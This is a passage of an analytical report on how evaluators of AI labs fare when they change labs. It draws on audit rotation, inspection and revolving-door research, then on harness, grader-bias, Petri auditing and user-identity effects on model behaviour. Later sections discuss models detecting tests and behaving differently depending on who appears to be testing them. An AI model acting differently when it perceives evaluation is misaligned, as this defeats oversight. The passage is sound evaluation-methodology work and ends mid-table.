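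Two occupations may involve much the same work, so in *How general is human capital?* Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg measured skill by the tasks people performed. They estimated that task-specific skill accounted for up to 52% of wage growth, and a 2008 draft adds that it was particularly important for university graduates. They also found that as people gained experience, they moved to work more similar to what they had done before.

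If experienced people avoid moves that would waste their skills, as that last finding suggests, the moves in any study of voluntary movers will harm performance less than the moves that never happened. A rule that forced evaluators to rotate between labs would produce some moves that they would otherwise avoid.

Workers who lose their jobs provide better evidence because they did not choose to leave. Poletaev and Robinson, in *Human capital specificity*, studied such workers in American surveys from 1984 to 2000. They described each job by four basic skills and measured how much the mix of skills differed between the old job and the new one. Wage losses followed changes in this mix more closely than changes in official industry or occupation. Displaced workers still choose among the offers they get, so some selection remains.

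All of this fits Gibbons and Waldman's theory and Lazear's model, in which employers want common skills in different proportions. It suggests that evaluators who moved from running tests at Northmere to running similar tests at Calder would keep most of their market value.

Market value, though, is a poor measure of how many faults someone finds. Suppose Ines's knowledge of Northmere's logs adds 10 to her output there. If Northmere keeps 60% of the gain, as in the earlier example of Becker's theory, her wage rises by only 4. If it keeps all of it, her wage doesn't rise, and an economist studying wages would see no firm-specific skill. The wage studies cover far more kinds of work than the surgeon study, but they could easily miss an effect like the one on patients' deaths, and deaths are the more relevant measure for judging oversight.

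### Clinicians who change software

Clinicians use electronic health record software to write notes, order tests and prescribe drugs. When a hospital replaces this software, the staff must learn a new tool but keep their employer, colleagues and medical knowledge. The switch is therefore a reasonable comparison for evaluators who change harness without changing lab.

Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues (2023), in *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, reviewed 40 publications on such changes. Four studies timed clinicians' work before and after the switch, in settings that ranged from an emergency department to a glaucoma practice, and all four found an immediate loss of productivity. The most thorough study in the review took place at Intermountain, an American health system. Its researchers tracked 41 measures every month for six and a half years, comparing four hospitals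 and 39 clinics that switched with two hospitals and ten clinics that had not yet done so. The recovery times in the review vary a good deal:

| Measure | After the switch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about the safety of children's medication, one health system | Rose fivefold | 3 months |
| Patient experience, ten hospitals | Fell in the first quarter | Second quarter |
| Productivity, glaucoma practice | Fell | 6 months |
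| Patient satisfaction, six Mayo Clinic sites | Fell | 9 to 15 months |
| Emergency waiting times, Intermountain | Rose | Within a year |
| Blood pressure control in diabetic patients, Intermountain | Fell in four regions | 7 to 16 months in two of them |
| New patient visits and laboratory orders, Intermountain | Fell | Not by the end of the study |
| Doctors' opinions of the system, three services | Usually fell | Usually still lower after two years |

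A study of 17 hospitals found no link between the switch and deaths within 30 days, readmissions or a standard set of safety failures. Hospitals have many safeguards that help prevent a slow computer from causing a death, and staff may have protected patients by working longer or seeing fewer of them. An evaluator with a fixed three weeks can't add time so easily, so if the new harness slows her down, she will probably run fewer tests or read fewer transcripts.

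Some of the recovery came from fixing the software. At one health system, warnings about drug interactions increased sixfold after the switch, then fell by 51% once staff had adjusted the settings. In two studies, clinicians accepted only 7.5% to 13% of warnings. An evaluator who adopts a new grading model could also face many false alarms. Practice might help her dismiss them faster, but someone would still have to adjust the grader.

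The disruption caused by switching is hard to isolate in these studies. Most of the hospitals replaced a basic system with a more capable one, so the benefits of the upgrade offset the disruption of learning it. Only four of the 40 publications describe a switch between systems of similar, high capability. Miake-Lye and colleagues also warn that many of the studies come from single sites with unusually strong research resources, and that hospitals may never publish their worst experiences.

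The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, is making the same change on a much larger scale. *Assessing Electronic Health Record (EHR) Use during a Major EHR Transition* followed 141 clinicians at the first hospital to switch. The time they spent in the system per patient fell steeply over the first four months and then more slowly over the rest of the year. Because the study began after the switch, it can't show whether they got back to their old speed.

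Later evidence is mixed. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, 75% of the 1,670 VA users who answered a question about efficiency in 2024 disagreed that the new system made them as efficient as possible. Few people would agree with that statement about any software, so the result is less negative than it seems. A VA spokesperson told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that the first six sites were at least as productive as before the switch. In November 2026, GAO reported that VA had switched another 13 medical centres within six months. VA officials said that four of them, in Michigan, were generally meeting their targets, though a survey of users was not yet complete. Output may have recovered while users still disliked the system, but the favourable reports come from VA, which is running the programme.

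### Why agencies stayed with a computer supplier

The time professionals take to recover from a switch matters less if they never switch. Greenstein (1990, published 1993), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, examined whether US government offices kept buying mainframe computers from their existing supplier. His main samples, restricted to offices that had one supplier or none, contained 559 to 613 purchases from 1972 to 1983. He estimated which of the five largest suppliers each office would choose.

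Other things being equal, a supplier other than IBM had about 17 times the odds of winning an office's next order against any given rival if the office already had one of its systems. IBM seemed to benefit much less. Of the offices that had only IBM systems, 56% chose IBM for their next purchase, whereas surveys of private companies found loyalty of around 90%. Observers had blamed congressional overseers, who allegedly obstructed orders from IBM.

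Greenstein found that the offices were attached more to compatible software than to a particular company. Many still had computers from IBM's old 1400 series, whose programs did not transfer well to its newer machines. These offices faced a costly conversion even if they stayed with IBM, and they were no more likely to choose IBM than if they had never owned one of its systems. Offices with a newer IBM 360 or 370 could upgrade without that trouble, and among them IBM's advantage as the existing supplier was only slightly smaller than its rivals' advantage with their own customers.

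Once an office had any system from a supplier, the amount it had invested in that supplier's equipment made little difference. Greenstein suggests this would make sense if most of the cost of switching was a single set-up cost, such as training staff and installing an operating system. The 30 days Ines would need to learn a new harness are similar, because they do not depend on how many evaluations she has already run with the old one.

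Satisfied customers also buy again, so repeat purchases do not prove lock-in. The difference between IBM's old and new machines is some evidence of it, since a customer who just liked IBM should have stayed whichever machine it had. But offices with newer machines may have needed what IBM's latest models did best. Greenstein accepted that his data could not measure lock-in directly. The data also do not show whether the offices that switched did worse work afterwards.

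For evaluators, the result suggests checking whether old tasks and records will run in a new tool, even one from the same lab. An evaluator whose tasks transfer easily can leave a lab's software with little work. If the lab releases an incompatible new version, she has to rewrite her tasks anyway, so that is a good time to consider a rival's tool.

### How large the loss is and how long it lasts

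After a change of software, performance seems to take months to recover, mostly between three and sixteen on the measures that did recover. A change of employer can take longer to recover from. Analysts took about two years at an equally capable bank, and five years or more at a weaker one. An evaluator who takes her harness and two colleagues to a lab that gives her good access may lose very little. If she arrives alone at a lab that restricts access, she may never regain her old performance there, because practice will not remove the restrictions.

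The surgeon study gives the best idea of how large the effect might be. Suppose an evaluator finds 80 of 100 serious faults at Northmere and misses 20. If her misses rose by 40% at a new lab, as deaths would for a newly arrived surgeon, she would miss 28 and find 72. The number she finds would fall by only a tenth, which could easily escape notice, but the public would face 8 more undetected faults. This calculation applies a result from surgery to another field and is not a forecast. A well-designed test with good documentation might do much better.

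Even a temporary loss could affect a whole evaluation. The imaginary test of Northmere's agent and METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic each lasted three weeks, which is shorter than every recovery time in the table. An evaluator new to a lab might finish her first report before she had learned to work well there, much as financial auditors can struggle in their first year with a client. If a different newcomer did the lab's next evaluation, that person would start with the same disadvantage.

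## What long familiarity does to auditors and inspectors

Financial auditors don't know at first which of a new client's controls are weak or which managers give evasive answers. Auditors who stay for years learn these things, but they may also come to like the client or stop looking hard. Regulators disagree about whether too little familiarity or too much is the greater danger. Since 2016 the European Union has made listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, with some extensions, whereas the US Congress blocked a similar rule in 2013.

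### New auditors and bad accounts

Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds reported in 2002 that audited earnings were less reliable in the first two or three years of an audit firm's work for a company. They measured reliability by abnormal accruals, the part of profit that rests on accounting estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain. Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared companies cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with similar companies that had a clean record, and then with all the clean companies they had data for. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's engagement, and they found no sign that it became more likely under long-serving auditors.

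New auditors may be easier to fool, but bad accounts can also cause short tenures. *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) explains that companies with poor accounts are more likely to quarrel with their auditors. The company may then replace the auditor with someone more lenient, or the auditor may resign to avoid the risk. Most of the older research can't distinguish this effect from new auditors doing bad work.

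Singer and Zhang worked around the problem by counting how many annual reports each misstatement affected, using 3,465 misstatements that companies made between 2000 and 2013 and later corrected. They counted an auditor's years with the client only up to the start of the misstatement, so a long misstatement could not lengthen the measured tenure. Compared with misstatements that began in an auditor's fourth to tenth year, those that began in the first three years were 9.4% shorter, and those that began after the tenth year were 6.4% longer. These differences are small. The average misstatement affected 1.2 annual reports, so 9.4% is about a tenth of one report.

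This method can measure detection time only for errors that were eventually found. If new auditors miss some errors that nobody finds later, the data omit them, so Singer and Zhang's finding about speed and Carcello and Nagy's finding about fraud could both be true.

The main sample also leaves out 2,318 misstatements during which the company changed auditor, and a new auditor should matter most in those cases. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 made it possible to study some of them, because the firm's clients had to change auditor regardless of the quality of their accounts. Singer and Zhang identified 87 former Andersen clients whose accounts were already misstated when they switched, and compared them with 868 similar companies that kept another large auditor throughout. The misstatements lasted an average of 2.98 years at the former Andersen clients and 3.43 years at the others.

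Some Andersen clients followed their old audit team to its new firm. Singer and Zhang couldn't observe which clients did this, so they scored each one from 0 to 5 on features that earlier research had linked to following the team. The gap shrinks as the score rises and, by their estimates, disappears at about 4. This suggests that the benefit came more from new people than from a new firm.

However, the new auditors could blame any error on Andersen, a disgraced rival, and they may have searched harder because they expected trouble. The effect was no larger among clients of the Andersen offices behind the worst scandals, which is some evidence against that explanation, although every former Andersen client was under some suspicion in 2002.

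### Countries that force a change

Where the law makes every company change auditor, the company's own motives for switching matter less, so the evidence ought to be cleaner. The few studies that Singer and Zhang review still don't agree:

| Country | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | First three years after a forced change, against later years | Earnings less reliable |
| Italy | Auditor's final three-year term, against earlier terms | Auditors more cautious |
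| Italy | Year immediately after a change | No sign that manipulation of earnings changed |
| Spain | Years with the rule, against years after its repeal | No difference in how often auditors warned that a company might fail |
| South Korea | Before and after the rule | No significant improvement |
| South Korea and Brazil | Before and after the rule | Less manipulation, and faster recognition of losses |

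The Spanish result means little, because Spain abandoned its rule before any company had to change auditor under it.

Italy has the longest experience, having required companies to change audit firm since 1975. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that incoming auditors there worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16% less. They more than recovered the discount through higher fees in later years, much as DeAngelo's account of low-balling predicts. The extra hours did not make up for the new auditors' lack of knowledge, since earnings were less reliable in the first three years than later.

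In 2006 Italy began requiring companies to change their audit partner, the senior accountant in charge of the audit, after six years, a limit it extended to seven in 2013. Companies still had to change audit firms after nine years. In *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) used data from 2006 to 2012 to separate the effects of the two rules. Their measures of unexplained adjustments to earnings fell by 26% to 36% when a new partner took over, but changing the firm brought no further improvement. Investors seemed to agree, because share prices followed reported earnings more closely after a change of partner and less closely after a change of firm.

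One explanation is that a new firm brings a fresh partner but lacks the old firm's working papers and team, and the two effects cancel out. If so, changing the partner is enough. Horton and colleagues also offer a second explanation. A partner who expects a rival firm to take over the client will work more carefully, to avoid the embarrassment of a competitor finding mistakes. Changing partners might then work only because a change of firm is coming. American research they cite found no improvement from changing partners alone, which fits the second explanation. However, they had no data from Italy under a partner-only rule to test it.

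### Inspectors who return to the same plant

Clothing brands and other companies hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses one large auditing company's records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compares each factory with itself over time, so permanent differences between factories could not explain the results. Managers at the auditing company said they assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that returning auditors were sent to factories with better conditions.

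An average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Teams recorded 6.2, or 4% fewer, if any member had audited the factory before, and 5.9 if the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. Each extra course that the team's best-trained member had taken added 0.14 recorded violations, so two more courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor. These courses taught specific skills, such as how to detect a doctored payroll. Short and colleagues found no clear benefit from a graduate degree.

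Factories fix problems between visits, and a second audit recorded almost one fewer violation than the first. Short and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of previous audits. They could not tell whether returning auditors overlooked violations, excused them, or correctly judged some too trivial to record.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah's *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017) avoided this difficulty by matching US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical-device plants with later product recalls, which inspectors don't control. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to the journal publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). An investigator's findings on a first visit predicted future recalls well. George Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma in 2017 that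 the same investigator's findings on repeat visits were "not nearly as predictive", and that a plant's risk of recall rose with repeat visits whatever the investigator reported.

Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* puts the increase at 57% after an investigator's third inspection of a firm. That figure rests on fairly few cases. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits but only 285 third or later ones. Investigators may also return more often to plants already in trouble, which would make familiarity look more harmful than it is. Rotating investigators is estimated to prevent 100 recalls a year, about 20%, but for the same reason that is better read as a high estimate.

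Ball attributed the pattern to complacent investigators. His co-author Enno Siemsen suggested another reason in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, that a plant relaxes its standards once its managers know the inspector. An AI developer could relax in the same way once it learns which internal systems a particular evaluator never examines, even if she is as diligent as ever.

Device inspectors did much better on their first visits than financial auditors did in their first years with a client, perhaps because inspectors' work varies less from site to site. Short and colleagues counted only violations that auditors interpret the same way everywhere, such as a locked emergency exit. An auditor can recognise such a violation on a first visit, but a company's accounts take much longer to understand. By the same reasoning, evaluators who run standard tests of dangerous capabilities could change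 labs more often than those who review a lab's internal monitoring.

### Examiners stationed inside banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York keeps teams of examiners inside the largest banks it supervises, much like embedded AI evaluators. After the financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), his team could ask anyone anything in 2009, and it wrote frankly because the 27-page report was supposed to stay confidential. The official inquiry into the crisis later released the report.

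Beim found a culture of groupthink in which managers sought consensus and findings were weakened as they moved up the hierarchy. Staff told his team that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. One staff member recalled seeing this deference set in within three weeks of starting an assignment, the same length as METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic.

Beim had also advised the New York Fed in 1997, when he recommended that examiners spend more time understanding the banks' businesses and monitor them continuously instead of once a year. His two reports are compatible. Examiners need to be close to a complicated bank to understand it, but an organisation that discourages dissent will waste much of what they learn.

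The evidence is limited. Beim's team conducted its interviews after the financial crisis, when people were looking for a cause, and had no comparison group of examiners based outside the banks. The problem may have been the managers at the New York Fed more than stationing examiners inside the banks.

Replacing the examiners would not have been simple either. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) reports that the supervision group was growing by 18% that year, faster than ever before. Many recruits came from the industry and knew it well, but the memorandum warns that they would need time to learn to think like supervisors. It adds that several senior managers had no background in supervision. The office was therefore relying on new examiners who were still learning the job, alongside experienced ones who deferred to the banks.

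### When the overseer hopes to be hired

An overseer can also defer to a company she barely knows if she wants to work there. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann studied US patent examiners, some of whom leave for the law firms that file patent applications. According to a summary by Boult, a firm of patent attorneys, the data cover more than 10,000 examiners and a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners made such a move. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Those patents made broader claims, and later inventors cited them less, which suggests that some should not have been granted.

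Tabakovic and Wollmann give two reasons to doubt that examiners were lenient toward their future employers just because they shared those firms' view of what deserves a patent. First, the leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners, and a shared view should not vary with the job market. Second, they reasoned that an examiner who hopes to move to a particular city will want to please several firms there. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they report that examiners extended much of the same leniency to other firms near the one that eventually hired them.

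*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined credit analysts who left a rating agency for a company they had been rating. It compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before moving, the analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers, but not to the other companies they covered.

Enforcement lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seem to behave differently. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) compared two hypotheses. Lawyers might go easy on cases to please the law firms they hope to join, or they might fight harder to impress those firms. According to Treasury & Risk's report on the 2012 version, which followed 336 lawyers through civil cases from 1990 to 2007, those who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC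 were more aggressive. They were more likely to name chief executives as defendants or to refer a case for criminal prosecution.

The study covers only disputes that reached court. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached that stage. A lawyer who wanted to do someone a favour would have good reason to do it then. Career paths are also a rough guide to motives, since a lawyer who wanted to leave but got no offer has the same employment record as one who never wanted to leave. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) described the research on the SEC as inconclusive.

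The results for lawyers and for analysts can both be true. Elisabeth Kempf, a finance researcher, found both patterns among credit analysts who rated complex securities and later left for investment banks. They were more accurate than their colleagues overall, but not on securities that their future employers had underwritten. Hope of a better job seems to make people work harder overall but go easier on the company they want to join. According to ProMarket, an economics publication, Kempf points out that analysts rarely rate a future employer before they move, so the harm to ratings as a whole is small.

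It may not be small in AI safety, because there are few labs and the best-known ones hire people with the skills that evaluators have. An evaluator who hopes to join Northmere has good reason to find impressive faults at Calder, and perhaps to describe Northmere's more gently. The patent results suggest that she might be lenient with several labs if they are in the same city and all hiring. A researcher could test this by comparing how severely evaluators wrote about their later employers with how severely colleagues rated the same evidence.

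### Matching the remedy to the problem

DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, which combines finding a fault with reporting it, explains much of the disagreement. A new evaluator might find 60% of serious faults and report 95% of those, so the public learns of 57%. Two years later she might find 85% but be so used to the lab's explanations that she reports only 70% of them, and the public learns of about 60%. In between, she might find 80% and report 90%, which gives 72%. A 2009 study that Singer and Zhang review found this pattern, with lower audit quality in both the early and the late years of an engagement, but only before the 2002 reforms. Singer and Zhang's own results don't show the early weakness.

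In this example, replacing the evaluator after two years would slightly reduce the share of faults the public learns about, from 60% to 57%. If her notes and a briefing let her successor find 75% of faults from the start, that share would instead rise to 71%.

Habit and friendship belong to individuals, so an evaluation organisation can deal with them by changing who leads the work while keeping its records, tools and other staff. The American nuclear regulator rotates its resident inspectors, and Short and colleagues recommend the same for factory auditors. Some managers they interviewed said that sending the same person back makes an audit faster and cheaper, which may explain why companies resist rotation. Charnock and colleagues make a similar case for keeping AI evaluators at one lab.

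Replacing the lead evaluator does not remove an organisation's dependence on a client's money or access, as the European Commission argued when it called for audit firms to change as well as partners. In the factory data, who paid the auditor had twice as large an effect as whether the auditor had been there before, which suggests changing the source of the money before changing the staff. Requiring labs to change evaluation organisations is a more expensive remedy because each new organisation bears the start-up costs again, and there is little sign from Italy's experience that it adds much.

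Rotation doesn't stop evaluators from hoping for a job at a lab, and it could encourage them by introducing them to more possible employers. Waiting periods are the usual remedy. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* describes one that bars former senior SEC officials from appearing before the agency on a client's behalf for a year, although they can still advise their new colleagues behind the scenes. Since 2010, American law has instead required credit rating agencies to disclose when an analyst joins a company she helped to rate, and to review her past ratings. This approach suits the evidence better than a waiting period, because the inflated ratings came before the move. When an evaluator leaves for a lab, the evaluation organisation could similarly ask a colleague to reread the transcripts behind that person's last few reports.

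Handovers between evaluators also need some care. Short and colleagues found that teams recorded fewer violations on average when at least one member had visited the factory before. An outgoing evaluator can explain how the lab's logs work and where she has already looked, but her successor should probably decide alone what counts as a fault.

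## How much AI test results depend on the harness and the grading model

An evaluator who moves from Northmere to Calder can usually bring her harness and grading model with her. The move will be easier if they work as well on Calder's models as they did on Northmere's. Researchers can check this by running the same model through different tools and comparing the scores. These experiments measure the tools, not the people who learned on them, and most test programming ability rather than honesty or other conduct.

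### The same model in different harnesses

Some published score gaps between harnesses are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness on a similar test, SWE-bench Verified, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

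*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a Princeton project that ran nine models through nine tests, with 21,730 attempts in all. Models usually did better with a harness written for the particular test than with a general-purpose one. This was true in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on fixing software bugs. On a web-browsing test, Claude models scored higher with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models with SeeAct, although neither company made either harness.

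Scores also vary between runs of the same setup. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that ten runs of one unchanged setup can differ by up to 6 points, yet almost all comparisons of harnesses run each combination only once. They therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the test. They used Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line.

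On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did a plain rerun. Changing the model changed 26%. Liu and Han also ran four models on a larger set of up to 445 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, averaged where they ran the test twice and rounded to whole numbers:

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
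| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93 | 95 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 78 | 79 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67 | 70 | 71 |

The one large gap is in OpenCode's score with Qwen3.8-27B. OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Yet with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. An evaluator therefore can't correct for her harness by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

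*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result from three open-weight models in three harnesses. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of harness 0.3%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that one harness could use 40 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as another for each solved task, but the same model's pass rates differed by no more than 8 points across harnesses.

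### Whether a model does better in its maker's harness

Labs design their coding agents around their own models, so a neutral harness might make those models look weaker than they are. METR tested this with its usual measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same models in the general-purpose harnesses METR normally uses.

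To allow for chance, METR recalculated the results many times from random samples of its data. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times the token budget barely changed its result.

One possible reason is that labs build these products for people who check in during a task. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although no user was there. METR also acknowledges that its connections to the two products were rough, and that a version of GPT-5 tuned for Codex might have done better.

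Newer models show the same weak pattern. In the table, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the lead was not significant after Liu and Han corrected for multiple comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, it passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. An earlier DeepSeek model did no better in DeepSeek's own harness than in the three others. Opus 4.5's gain of almost 10 points in Claude Code is therefore at the high end of the results.

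*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 long research tasks, all in Claude Code. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 came first, which could have been because Anthropic also makes Claude Code. But the ranking stayed the same when GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code ran in their own makers' harnesses. The main benefit of the switch was that each model's results varied less from run to run. An evaluator who ran each model only once in a rival's harness could mistake an unlucky run for a lack of ability.

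Models could gain a bigger advantage from running in their own lab's harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another. If labs train future models mainly inside their own products, tests in neutral harnesses could start to understate what those models can do.

The interface an evaluator uses to reach a model also affects the results. Most developers accept requests in a common format based on one of OpenAI's interfaces, but their own formats may support more features. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, measured a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and the common one. An evaluator new to MiniMax could easily underrate its model by using the common interface, even with the same harness.

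Simpler tests depend less on these choices. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and got scores from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers' own scores on that test also matched those of independent testers.

Tests of how models behave may depend more on the setup. When AISI tested whether models disclose that they are AI, the wording of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in their answers, while the choice of model explained 10% to 18%. An evaluator who learned to write questions in one lab's style might use that style with every model she tests.

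### Grading models that favour their own output

If the evaluator uses Northmere's model to grade both labs' agents, it may grade Northmere's more leniently. Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own output self-preference. Counting how often a model prefers its own answers is a poor measure of this bias, because those answers may be better.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer test of self-preference, which compares how often a grading model votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for another model's equally weak answers to the same questions. If those rates were 40% and 35%, only the 5-point difference would count as self-preference. The other 35 points reflect the grader's difficulty with hard questions, whoever answers them.

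Another method is to keep the answer fixed and change the grader. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with medical answers and found that every grading model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked it. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

Detailed scoring rules don't remove graders' bias toward their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures this bias with a ratio, where 1 means a grader treats its own output the same as other models' output. Among the outputs graders found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for health questions. In programming, it rose to 1.88 for outputs the grader recognised as its own.

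However, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when graders were not told whose work they were scoring and, if anything, a small bias against their own work. Graders scored a choice higher when told it was their own and lower when told it was another model's, whether or not the label was true.

The studies may disagree because they asked models to grade different things. Chae and colleagues had models score selections instead of written answers, which removed most stylistic clues. The medical answers contained many such clues, as do the transcripts that safety evaluators grade. Hiding the developer's name is easy and worth doing, but it probably won't be enough because those clues would remain.

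Grading with a different model from the same company may not be enough either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises earlier research in which graders favoured models from their own family and models that behaved like the graders.

Even a modest bias could distort a comparison between labs. Suppose both Northmere's and Calder's agents conceal failure in 10 of 400 runs, and Northmere's grader catches 6 of its own agent's cases and 8 of Calder's. Northmere's agent then appears to conceal failure 25% less often. Reading 100 unflagged records from each lab would rarely expose such a small difference in missed cases. Evaluators have a practical way to check for this bias: they can grade every run again with a model from a third developer, then have a person read the transcripts on which the graders disagree.

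### Petri's auditor and judge

Each run of Petri, the free tool from Anthropic's fellowship, starts with a seed, a short instruction describing a situation to explore. The model that runs the test, called the auditor, uses the seed to write the target model's background instructions and to invent tools and their results. According to Anthropic, the auditor can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach, or write the beginning of the target's reply. A judge model then scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on several kinds of concerning behaviour.

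Anthropic's *Petri* applied 111 seeds to 14 leading models and drew out behaviour such as deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, has more than 170 seeds. Anthropic has used the tool to assess each of its models since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The choice of seeds, auditor and judge can affect how a model scores. An auditor may be better at exposing faults in models it resembles, and a judge may grade those faults leniently in models similar to itself. It is unclear whether Petri would rank the labs' models in the same order with a different auditor or judge. A good experiment would run the same seeds on the same models with auditors and judges from several labs, changing one at a time. Without that evidence, a small lead for a Claude model shouldn't count for much when other Claude models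 ran and graded the test, though a large lead is harder to explain by the choice of auditor and judge.

The evidence on changing the auditor's materials is better. Anthropic reports that fellows gave Petri's auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. The audits were then judged more realistic in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic audits, although it covers only one kind of misconduct.

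Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which tests a model with its real background instructions and harness. A lab can easily provide these for its own models. An outside evaluator may have them for Northmere's model but not for Calder's, so Calder's model could more easily detect the test. She should then ask Calder for the same materials or report that the two tests were not equally realistic.

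### Who the model thinks it is talking to

A model's behaviour can also depend on who appears to be testing it. In August 2026, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks while changing the user's name, e-mail address and occupation. The 280 identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans.

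With the well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said. When it acted as a grader, its scores were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction. The effects were much larger for a few individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

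Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the study on 24 models from several companies, and 22 of them showed lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, so the effect does not look like simple loyalty to an employer. An Anthropic address alone also affected many of the models, though less consistently.

Claude Code shows the model the user's email address when she logs in with an Anthropic account, but not when she pays for access through the API. An embedded evaluator who uses a company account may therefore look like an employee to the model, while an outside tester may look like an anonymous user. If the two get different results, some of the difference could come from the account rather than their skill or access. A well-known evaluator's identity may affect results in this way at every lab.

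The average effects are small, and well-known AI figures got about as many outright refusals as anyone else. In a small pilot, identity had no detectable effect when the model judged whether transcripts showed cheating, perhaps because that question was more objective. Three of four detailed scoring guides also closed the grading gap. Most of the study used short, fixed prompts, so it can't show how much identity matters when an agent works for hours.

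A model's reasoning may not show whether recognising the user affected its behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes mentioned recognising the user, but that this is "no longer visible" in newer ones. A more reliable check is to repeat part of the test under several identities, including an ordinary customer's, and see whether the results change.

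### Choosing a setup and reporting it

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, advises evaluators to choose a harness according to the claim they want to test:

| Claim | Setup OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
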